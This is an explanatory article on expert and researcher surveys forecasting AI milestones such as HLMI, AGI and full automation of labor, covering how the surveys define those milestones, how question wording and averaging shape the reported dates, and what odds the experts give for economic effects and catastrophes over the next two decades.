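# Expert forecasts that the next two decades will be decisive for technology, and how to weigh them

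## What does it mean to say that the next two decades will be decisive?

Long-range technology forecasts are estimates of what machines will be able to do years or decades from now, and of how much they will change society. The best-known ones today are about artificial intelligence (AI). Company heads, economists and AI researchers have made them, in anything from one sentence in a blog post to a full table of probabilities. Many forecasters expect the period up to the 2040s to determine the course of technology for a long time afterwards.

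In a blog post, *The Intelligence Age* (September 23, 2024), OpenAI head Sam Altman predicted that within "the next couple of decades" people would have powers that "would have seemed like magic to our grandparents". Mark Zuckerberg gave a shorter period in *Personal Superintelligence*, an open letter about AI far more capable than people, which Meta published on July 30, 2025. He wrote that the rest of the decade, about five years, "seems likely to be the decisive period" for the path the technology takes.

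Statements like these can contain four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- a capability will exist;
- people will use it widely;
- its effects will be very large;
- the outcome will be hard to reverse.

All four claims are in Zuckerberg's letter. He wrote that superintelligence was in sight, that Meta would bring it to everyone, and that the result would in some ways be a new era for humanity. The word "decisive" adds the claim about reversal, because a period is not decisive if people can easily change course afterward. He gave no reason why a path taken by 2030 could not be changed in 2040. Altman's sentence about magic is a much weaker claim about capability, and he added that the phenomenon was not new, only faster.

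Each claim can be true while the next is false. A machine that drives a freight truck better and more cheaply than a person could exist while almost nobody uses it, because regulators withhold a license or insurers refuse cover. If every freight company did adopt it, the effects might still be modest, with shipping getting cheaper, drivers finding other jobs, and national output growing about as fast as before. Even if the effects were enormous and whole regions lost their main source of work, a later government could still tax the machines until companies went back to human drivers. The change would become hard to reverse only once the skills, firms or political support needed to go back were gone.

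The events these claims describe also need not happen in that order. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned with AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong. Such a system could have vast and permanent effects without wide use, while only one laboratory was running it.

In practice, forecasters separate a technology's capabilities from its effects. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked academic economists, AI-company employees, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and the general public about the US economy. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual economic growth of 2.5%, only a little above the 2.0% typical of other medium-run forecasts. The economists' reasons for expecting modest growth included slow adoption and historical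 base rates, meaning how often comparable things have happened before.

### The milestones

Most surveys of AI timing concern a defined milestone, and the definitions differ enough to change the question. The research group AI Impacts runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a series of surveys of researchers who have published at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 round, which used two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people.

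Both definitions came with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so both concern capability alone. Respondents dated them decades apart, even though they look almost equivalent, since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. One possible explanation, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) raised in the preprint of the same study, is that some respondents read FAOL as requiring adoption despite the instruction. If so, even specialists who have just been told to consider only capability find it hard to separate from use.

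The abbreviation HLMI doesn't always mean the same thing either. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, used it for *human*-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is a lower bar than requiring machines to do every task.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most loosely defined of the terms. It roughly means AI that matches or beats skilled humans across most intellectual work, but each survey fills in the details differently. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a repeated survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical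 occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A footnote to the same article instead describes the milestone as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Both definitions leave out physical work such as wiring a house, which HLMI's wording includes, so AGI in LEAP's sense could arrive well before HLMI.

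Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can sensibly plan for being inside the cloud, although no single step takes them into it, and the concept becomes less useful as they get closer. He notes that a February 2026 article in *Nature* already counted the best current systems as AGI. He sets the bar somewhat higher but agrees that this is debatable.

### Reading a forecast

Forecasters can fix a date and give a probability ("a 30% chance by 2046"), or fix a probability and give a date ("a 50% chance by 2050"). Either answer gives a point on the same cumulative curve, F(*t*) = P(*T* ≤ *t*), the probability that the event has happened by year *t*, where *T* is the unknown year of arrival. The curve never falls, and it may stay below 100% because the event may not happen at all.

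In LEAP's spring 2026 round, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, with arrival defined as more than half of LEAP's own panelists agreeing that AGI exists. Assuming it does arrive by then, the experts' median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. If we treat these medians as one person's answers, multiplying by 0.8 gives rough overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%.

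| By the year | Chance, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Rough overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

A straight line between the first two points puts the overall chance of AGI by 2046, the end of the next two decades, at about one in three. The 2050 median is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Without that condition, the curve crosses 50% in the late 2050s.

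The median year is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. It is not a prediction that the event will happen in that year. Around 2050, the first column of the table rises by about two percentage points a year, so someone with this curve gives 2050 itself a chance of about one in fifty. Reaching the end of 2050 without AGI would hardly count against the forecast, which gave a 50% chance to later dates.

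A forecast's most likely year, the mode, can be far from its median. Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI advances very fast. Ord reports that Kokotajlo's probability curve for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 10th to 90th percentile range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks people hear a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has happened.

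The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes the *Guardian* and other newspapers for comparing the forecasters' old most likely year with a newer figure of a different kind, a model's output at median settings. Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move from 2028 to the end of 2030 over nine months, but the newspapers' comparison did not measure that change.

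The average arrival date is an even worse summary because, as *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline* points out, it is undefined for anyone who gives even a small probability to "never". Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends quoting at least two points from the forecast, such as the dates by which the probability of arrival reaches 20% and 80%, so that readers see the spread as well as the middle.

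### Where the forecasts come from

Individual statements give the most detail about one person's reasons, but often no probability. Fell reports in *3 tech pioneers on the biggest AI breakthroughs* that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told the World Economic Forum that AI would bring "the most transformational moment" of all our lifetimes. No event would clearly prove that wrong. Such statements show what prominent people are willing to say in public, and journalists and conference organizers don't choose speakers at random from those who know the subject.

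People can sign the same joint statement while disagreeing about how likely its forecast is. Four economists released Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) on July 13 with more than 200 signatures, including those of 16 Nobel laureates, and within days it had nearly 2,000. Its first sentence reads "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", and its second adds that this "could" drive a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution. Someone who puts the chance at 5% and someone who puts it at 90% could both honestly sign that. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributes the breadth of support to wording that the organizers kept "tight and vague".

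Economists with very different expectations of AI backed the statement. Daron Acemoglu of MIT signed, although he estimated in 2024 that realistic near-term adoption of AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, an estimate that Karger and colleagues place at the skeptical end of the literature. Anton Korinek, one of the organizers, said in the release that AI may give societies "only a few years" to adapt. (Korinek is on leave from the University of Virginia to lead economic research at the AI company Anthropic, according to Buie-Moltz (2026), in *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*.) Refusing to sign doesn't clearly show what someone expects from AI either. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution sharply attacked the statement but granted that AI might have big effects. He objected to the call for policymakers to steer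 a technology they do not yet understand.

Surveys ask everyone the same question and collect numerical answers, so they can show how much opinions vary. The 2023 ESPAI had 2,778 respondents. Grace and colleagues caution that these respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. A single round of a survey also cannot show whether a respondent's forecasts are reliable.

Repeated panels and tournaments partly fix that. LEAP's organizers return to the same people, so they can tell a change of mind from a change in who answered. They can also check short-range forecasts as the dates pass. Many panels include superforecasters, a term from research on geopolitical forecasting for people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two. According to Hadshar, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament took 80 superforecasters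 and 89 experts through four stages of discussion over four months, with incentives to be accurate and to write persuasive reasons. But skill at predicting near-term events may not carry over to radically new ones decades away, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes.

Panel forecasts can also be misreported. For one LEAP question, the organizers asked what percentage of panelists in 2030 would judge that AI progress had been "rapid", then described the answers as the probability of rapid progress. These two numbers can differ widely. A forecaster who expects a quarter of the panel to vote for "rapid" expects that option to lose, and may think its chance of winning is tiny. A critic pointed this out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the LEAP team corrected the wording.

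### Consensus and aggregate

Experts have a consensus when most of them hold the same view. An aggregate forecast is a single forecast computed from many people's answers, and it may match nobody's view. If ten researchers each give a 50% chance of some milestone by 2046, their average is 50% and they have a consensus. If five say 2% and the other five say 98%, the average is still 50%, but they have no consensus.

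ESPAI's headline dates come from averaging forecasts that differ widely. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, then averaged the curves at every year. Adamczewski went back to the individual answers and found that the probabilities for full automation of labor by 2080 or 2100 cluster near zero and near certainty, with the average falling between the two clusters. The answers for high-level machine intelligence are less extreme but also vary widely. When he combined the two milestones, the median expert gave a 20% chance by 2048, while a quarter gave less than 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%.

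The published ESPAI chart can mislead readers into thinking that respondents' opinions converged between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues explain that the confidence band is narrower around the 2023 curve because the sample grew. The band shows how precisely the survey estimates the average view, not how many people share it.

A wide aggregate curve can therefore come from people who are each unsure, or from people who are each fairly sure of different things. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the total variation in expert forecasts from LEAP's first rounds to each person's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between people. Researchers may underestimate how much they disagree. When the ESPAI team asked 671 respondents how far they differed from the typical AI researcher on the date of HLMI, 44% answered "not much"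 and only 10% "a lot".

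## What odds do surveys give for the next twenty years?

Much of the survey evidence on the years up to 2046 comes from LEAP and ESPAI, and their odds differ a good deal. LEAP's experts in effect give AGI about a one-in-three chance by then. The AI researchers who answer ESPAI give about one in two for HLMI, which seems harder to reach than AGI, but only about one in seven for FAOL. All of these figures had to be calculated because the headline results are for other years.

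### When LEAP's panel expects AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year project. About once a month, the institute puts new questions to experts (AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists), superforecasters and members of the public. The AGI dates come from the eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

AGI counts as having arrived once most of the panel agrees that it exists, so panelists were forecasting the panel's future judgment. A future panel might take years to accept a system that already meets the definition, or might accept one that falls short.

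The definition requires the AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional at the 2025 level, so people who get better at their jobs with AI's help don't raise the threshold. The footnote about top human performance would make AGI harder to reach, and anyone who answered with that wording in mind would presumably have named a later year.

The one-in-three chance for 2046 starts from the experts' median conditional chances of 25% by 2039 and 50% by 2050. The year 2046 is seven elevenths of the way from 2039 to 2050. A straight line between the two points therefore gives 25% plus seven elevenths of another 25%, or about 41%. That figure still assumes AGI this century, and removing the assumption means multiplying by the experts' 80% chance that it holds:

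P(AGI by 2046) = P(AGI by 2046, given AGI before 2100) × P(AGI before 2100) ≈ 0.41 × 0.80 ≈ 0.33

Similar arithmetic gives the year when the overall odds reach 50%. The conditional chance must then be 0.50 / 0.80, or 62.5%, which is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065. The halfway point between those years falls in 2057, seven years after the date in the institute's headline finding.

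Drawing a straight line adds little error, because the conditional chance for 2046 must lie between 25% and 50% whatever the shape of the curve, which puts the overall chance between 20% and 40%. Multiplying medians is riskier, because the expert who gives the median answer to one question may not give the median answer to the other.

Suppose three experts give AGI a 95%, 80% and 30% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 70%, 41% and 10% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2046. Their overall chances for 2046 are then about 67%, 33% and 3%, and the median is 33%, the same as the product of the medians for the two questions. If the first expert instead answers 41% to the second question, the second 10% and the third 70%, the medians for the two questions stay the same, but the overall chances become 39%, 8% and 21%, with a median of 21%. People who feel sure that AGI will come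 probably also tend to expect it sooner, so the first pairing is more realistic. One in three is a fair but approximate reading of the experts' answers.

Superforecasters gave slightly higher odds. They also gave an 80% chance before 2100, but their median year was 2047, so their overall chance was 40% by 2047 and a little less by 2046.

The highlights of the next two waves, which ran from May to July 2026, give no new AGI dates. A panel asked today might well name earlier years. Todd (2026) found in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that experts and superforecasters had mostly expected too little from AI over the preceding 18 months.

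### How much AI might matter by 2040

In the same wave, panelists rated AI's likely importance in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards, for example, are at Level 7, "technology of the decade". Each panelist divided 100% probability among the levels, and the institute averaged their answers.

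| Level of AI's impact in 2040 | Comparable to | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, technology of the century | electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10, technology of the epoch | the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| 8 or higher | | 70% | 65.5% |

These odds are far higher than the odds of AGI. The same interpolation used for 2046 gives AGI an overall chance of about 22% by 2040, while the average expert gives a 70% chance that AI will be at least as important as electricity by then. Someone who held both views would have to see at least a 48% chance that AI will be that important without AGI having arrived. The experts evidently don't think AI must outdo professionals in every desk job before it can change society on that scale.

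The gap is much smaller for a technology as important as agriculture. Experts give Levels 9 and 10 a combined 35%, compared with 22% for AGI. The Richter figures are averages, while the AGI figures come from medians, and a minority with very high expectations raises an average more than a median. This difference could explain much of a 13-point gap, but hardly one of 48 points.

The odds depend heavily on how large a change counts as "decisive". Electricity changed nearly every industry and household, but someone could accept that AI will do the same and still doubt that the 2030s will determine the course of the following centuries. If only a change on the scale of agriculture counts, the experts' odds for 2040 fall from 70% to 35%.

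Expectations had risen since the panel first answered this question in the summer of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute matched the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, so a change in the panel's membership cannot explain the rise. The experts' average level went from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25.

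About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. The average level is also a crude measure, because the step from credit cards to electricity may not be as large as the step from electricity to agriculture. The level each person thought most likely is easier to interpret. Among the matched experts, the share who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters' most common choice had changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century" by spring 2026.

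### Growth, harm and the next twenty years

Economic forecasts give some idea of what these ratings mean in practice. Karger and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that AI progress is rapid, with systems surpassing people at many cognitive and physical tasks. Even then, experts expected US growth of only about 4% a year. They expected the share of adults in the labor force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and AI to cause about half of that decline, or roughly 10 million lost jobs. The researchers describe such shifts as large but historically precedented.

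Experts in LEAP's tenth wave (June 16 to July 7, 2026) gave a similar answer for advanced economies as a group. In the survey's scenario of rapid progress by 2030, the median expert expected these economies to grow by 5% in 2050 and gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. An economy doubles in about 14 years at 5% annual growth, compared with 35 years at the 2% of the past two decades. The forecasters expected average life satisfaction worldwide to stay almost flat until 2040, however fast AI advances.

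These numbers are more striking because the scenario describes AI that can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, which goes beyond LEAP's AGI. Panelists who assumed this still expected a rich world in 2050 that grows about as fast as some countries have grown before. Either they think slow adoption, regulation and other bottlenecks would hold back even very capable machines for two decades, or they have not thought through the scenario's consequences.

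Only one wave 8 question, on AI's overall impact on the United States, used a window of exactly twenty years. Among experts, 57.5% expected the impact to be somewhat or very positive, as did 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public. The question did not cover how large the impact would be. Experts' views also varied by subject. While 72.7% thought AI would make people better at solving problems, 68.4% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships.

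The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in Wave 9 (May 19 to June 10, 2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The superforecasters' median was 70% and the public's 35%. Experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happens by the end of 2050, will happen by 2035, which implies about a 31% chance by 2035.

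Societies recover from disasters of that size. Experts give much lower odds of harm that would be hard to undo. The institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Experts also gave roughly a 25% chance that, with rapid progress, at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies would turn authoritarian by 2040. That change can also be hard to reverse, though countries have returned from authoritarian rule.

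The panel gives lower odds to stronger claims. It considers AI more likely than not to be as important as electricity by 2040, and gives AGI by 2046 about a one-in-three chance and a mass catastrophe by 2050 a chance of a few percent. None of the questions is directly about whether the next two decades will determine the course of everything after them.

### What AI researchers have said since 2016

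ESPAI is the longest-running survey series of its kind. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the results of ESPAI's fourth round, held in December 2024. The project did not publish them until September 2026.

| Round | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
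| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

A Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the figures for the 2024 round. (It puts the 2022 date for HLMI at 2059, where the journal paper on that round has 2060.)

The 2023 results include a second point on each curve, enough to estimate the odds for 2046. Grace and colleagues found a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and 50% by 2047, so the chance by 2046 is just under 50%. It is somewhat above 50% on the 2024 figures, which reach 50% in 2042. FAOL had a 10% chance by 2037 and 50% by 2116, and a straight line between those points gives about 15% by 2046.

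Respondents also had to give their HLMI odds on the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", an instruction that the FAOL questions lacked. Someone who sees a real danger of a world war or a devastating pandemic before 2046 would have to lower the HLMI figure to get an overall chance. For both HLMI and FAOL, respondents had to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

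ESPAI's dates of 2042 for one milestone and 2098 for the other imply about even odds of reaching the first in the next twenty years and a low chance of reaching the second. The two survey questions are nearly the same, so anyone who quotes only 2042 is choosing the more dramatic answer.

The survey also contains an indirect estimate. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median time to cover the rest would be 19 years from 2023, or until about 2042. This is close to the HLMI date and far from the FAOL one. But the estimate is for individual research areas, and reaching human-level performance in all of them would take as long as the slowest one.

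### The jump between 2022 and 2023

The forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. During those fourteen months, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and AI became a subject of daily news and government hearings.

The survey also broadened its sample, inviting authors from two conferences in 2022, NeurIPS and ICML, and from six venues in 2023. This alone could have produced the jump if the newcomers had been more optimistic, but Grace and colleagues found that their opinions were similar to those of researchers from the original two venues. They also tested the change in the HLMI date among respondents who had answered in the same question format, and found it far too large to be due to chance.

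Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys had 32 tasks in common, including folding laundry and writing a good high-school history essay. On average, the date for even odds moved one year earlier, but for 11 of the tasks it moved later. Most of the tasks were expected within a decade, so their dates had less room to move. Still, respondents changed their minds most about the distant, abstract milestone, for which they had the least evidence.

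In the 2024 round, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was another five years earlier, and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) was another eighteen years earlier. Respondents answered before 2025 began, so their forecasts don't reflect anything that happened in 2025 or 2026, and the results were published more than a year and a half after the survey.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

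About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, which implies some 18,500 invitations. For 2024, Portfolio reports a lower rate of 10%, with 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations. The organizers then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 replies.

Low response rates are common in surveys of busy professionals, but they can bias the results. When AI Impacts posted a summary of the 2023 results on a discussion forum, one reader objected that researchers who think a lot about human-level AI may be more willing to answer a long questionnaire about it, and may also expect it sooner.

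Grace and colleagues checked for differences in participation and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about traits the organizers could look up for everyone on the list, but nobody knows what the people who didn't respond think about HLMI. If the 15% who answered give it an average chance of 50% by 2047, and the other 85% would have said 30%, the average for the whole group would be 33%. No evidence shows a gap that large, but the checks could not have ruled it out.

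A survey's forecast can change with its mix of respondents, even if no one's opinion changes. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America, so a survey with a larger share of the first group would report an earlier date.

According to Portfolio, the survey's organizers think the 2024 sample probably also under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies. ESPAI finds its respondents through published papers, and those companies are publishing less, so the people who work with the most advanced systems before anyone else sees them are less and less likely to be invited.

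### What would follow human-level AI

ESPAI's respondents do not expect the largest effects of HLMI to come immediately. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after HLMI, and an 80% chance thirty years after. For AI vastly better than people at every profession, the medians were 10% after two years and 60% after thirty. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the same 20% and 80% for faster progress in the earliest round.

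If HLMI arrives in 2042, the twenty-year period ends only four years later, and these answers imply that a dramatic speed-up is unlikely by then. A typical respondent could think it more likely than not that machines will be able to do every task by 2046, and still expect most of the upheaval in the 2050s and 2060s. The years before 2046 might still be decisive if choices made then determine how the upheaval goes, but the survey did not cover that.

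In the 2024 round of ESPAI, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that advances in AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. The average was 18.3%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that the 2023 round used four wordings of the question and got similar medians, 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. This question is the closest ESPAI comes to asking about something irreversible, but its general version sets no deadline, so the 10% cannot be read as a chance for the next twenty years.

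### Why the harder milestone has the earlier date

LEAP's definition of AGI is easier to meet than HLMI because it excludes physical work and allows the system to cost more than human labor, so AGI should come first. Yet the ESPAI researchers gave even odds of HLMI by 2042, while LEAP's experts, who answered almost a year and a half later and had seen much more capable systems, gave even odds of AGI by about 2057.

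The two surveys polled different groups. Everyone in ESPAI has published AI research, whereas LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers, who may give more weight to obstacles outside the laboratory. The surveys also asked about different events. HLMI only has to be feasible, but LEAP's AGI has to be on sale and a majority of a panel has to recognize it. Finally, ESPAI's date excludes the risk of wars and other disruptions to science, while LEAP's 80% chance of AGI this century includes it.

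The choice of statistic may matter as much as any of this. ESPAI's published dates come from averaging all respondents' curves, while LEAP's are medians. In the 2016 survey, the median answer for FAOL was 100 years, or 2116, while the averaged curves gave 2136. The effect is larger in the 2023 data, where Adamczewski put the median expert's chance for the two milestones combined at only 20% by 2048. By that measure, the researchers ESPAI surveyed are more cautious about the next two decades than LEAP's panel.

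Other writers also sometimes repeat the dates without the original definitions. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), reports the 2047 date but describes HLMI as the ability to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The survey respondents were forecasting a much harder milestone, so attaching the weaker definition to their date makes them look much more cautious than they were.

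The news outlet Cybernews ran the newest survey, questioning 103 AI researchers online between October 1 and 9, 2026. It used the loosest definition of AGI among these surveys, a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones outside its original training, at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible.

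In total, 66% of these researchers placed AGI no later than 2031. This is a share of people, not a probability, because each respondent picked one period without saying how sure they were. With 103 respondents, sampling error alone could shift the figure by about nine points either way. Of all respondents, 52.4% said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. The two shares add up to 118%, so at least 18% of respondents gave both answers, and some of them presumably expect the breakthrough within five years.

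## How far do experts agree, and how much depends on the wording?

ESPAI randomly assigned researchers to different versions of the same questions, so differences between the groups' odds can't be explained by the survey reaching different kinds of people. In 2023, one group estimated the chance that HLMI would arrive within 20 years, and the median answer was 30%. Another group estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 50%, and the median answer was 20. The odds of HLMI by 2043 were therefore 30% or 50%, depending on the question. For FAOL, which looks like nearly the same event, the median chance within 20 years was 2%.

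These figures are raw answers, which Adamczewski tabulated just as respondents gave them, before any curve fitting or averaging.

### Asking for a probability or for a year

ESPAI calls a question fixed-years if it names a year and fixed-probabilities if it names a probability. Each person saw only one format throughout the survey. For HLMI, fixed-years respondents gave the probability for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and fixed-probabilities respondents gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%.

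Random halves of one population gave different forecasts depending on the question format, though their answers should have been roughly the same. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years gave median answers of 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI and 20 years for a 50% chance. Those who were given years and asked for probabilities gave median answers of 10% at 10 years and 50% at 40 years, twice as long in both cases.

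Grace and colleagues found the same doubling after fitting curves to the answers, with a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years in one format and 34 in the other. The published date of 2047 combines the two. The 17-year gap between formats is larger than the 13-year shift in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That shift is still real, because both surveys used the same mix of formats. Even the format with the later forecast gave 34 years in 2023, less than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022. ESPAI is therefore a better guide to changes in researchers' expectations than to the expectations themselves.

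The effect also appears in questions about a single job. Respondents asked for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 gave a median of 50%. Among those asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.

One possible reason is that asking when the odds will reach 90% presupposes that they will. Someone who doubts the whole idea can answer 0% to a fixed-years question, but in the other format they can express that doubt only by entering an absurdly large number of years. Most people who have to give a date will presumably give a normal-sounding one.

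### Tasks and occupations

Whether the question is about tasks or occupations matters even more. In the published 2023 results, the forecast date for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers occupations, is 69 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers tasks. The gap was more than fifty years in every other round.

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates. If respondents take the two milestones to be the same event, the gap is purely a framing effect. But the questions also differ in other ways. For example, respondents who fear war or disaster might give a later date only for FAOL, because the HLMI question asks them to assume no major disruption to science.

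That fear would have to be extreme to explain the whole difference. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years if science is undisturbed, and FAOL a 2% chance over the same period whether or not science is disturbed. If the two milestones are the same event, the researcher must think the chance of undisturbed science is at most 2% divided by 30%, or one in fifteen, and hardly any researcher can be that pessimistic about the next two decades.

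The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before reaching FAOL, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated and estimated a date for that too. Full automation cannot come before that date, so they had already worked out a lower limit for their FAOL answer. HLMI also requires machines to do the hardest task of all, but the question doesn't prompt respondents to think about what that task might be. If this is the cause, the FAOL answers may be more carefully considered than the HLMI answers.

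Respondents may have taken FAOL to include adoption. The study's preprint suggests that they may also picture physical work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. The survey did not vary these features one at a time, so its results cannot separate their effects.

Readers of the research mostly see the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates.

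### How far apart the answers are

Some of the apparent disagreement among experts comes from asking them different questions. The raw answers are a fairer test of how far they agree, because everyone in a given row of this table answered the same question in the same format.

| Question in 2023 | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% | 34.7% |
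| Chance of FAOL within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% | 12.3% |
| Years until 50% chance of HLMI | 7 | 20 | 50 | 1,310 |
| Years until 50% chance of FAOL | 20 | 70 | 200 | about 784,000 |

Experts disagree widely about the chance of HLMI within 20 years. About 15% of respondents put it at 4% or less, and about 15% put it at 75% or more, so the middle 70% of answers to the same wording span 71 points. Switching between the two formats moves the typical answer by 20 points, from 30% to 50%. Wording therefore has a large effect, but most of the disagreement would remain if every survey used the same questions.

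Individual respondents were also unsure. The median fixed-probabilities answers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years and a 90% chance within 50. That range is about as wide as the spread in the years different people gave for a 50% chance, which fits the roughly equal split between personal uncertainty and disagreement that Murphy and colleagues found in LEAP.

FAOL answers form two clusters, near 0 and near 1, only for dates as late as 2080 and 2100, where Adamczewski calls opinion "extremely polarised". For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of respondents give FAOL a very low chance and a minority give it a high one. Most respondents consider FAOL nearly certain by 2500, but a sizeable group does not.

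A split like this is hard to explain by different readings of the same evidence about AI progress, because such differences would normally leave many people in between. Some respondents may think that a few occupations will always defeat machines, or may understand "all occupations" more strictly than others do. (The curves behind these clusters also rely on extrapolation, since the survey's fixed-years questions about FAOL stopped at 50 years.)

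LEAP's experts also disagree about more concrete outcomes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of the panel expected AI-discovered drugs to account for at least half of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected 10% or less.

Experts can also agree on a forecast while disagreeing about the assumptions behind it. Karger and colleagues found that economists gave fairly similar forecasts of US growth, but their forecasts diverged when they were asked to assume rapid AI progress. Most of their disagreement about the long run was over how very capable AI would affect the economy, rather than how soon it would exist. Many of these economists gave similar overall forecasts partly because they thought rapid progress was unlikely, so their different views of its effects changed those forecasts little.

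### Why a larger survey looks more unanimous

The narrow band around ESPAI's average curve shows how much the average changes across many random samples of the respondents, in which the same person can appear more than once. The average changes less when there are more respondents.

The standard error of an average is usually calculated as *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of individual answers and *n* is the number of respondents. Suppose the standard deviation is 30 percentage points. With 400 respondents, the standard error is 30/20, or 1.5 points, and a 95% band extends about 3 points on either side of the average. With 1,600 respondents, the standard error is 30/40, or 0.75 points, and the band extends about 1.5 points on either side. Respondents disagree just as much in the larger survey, since the standard deviation of their answers is still 30 points.

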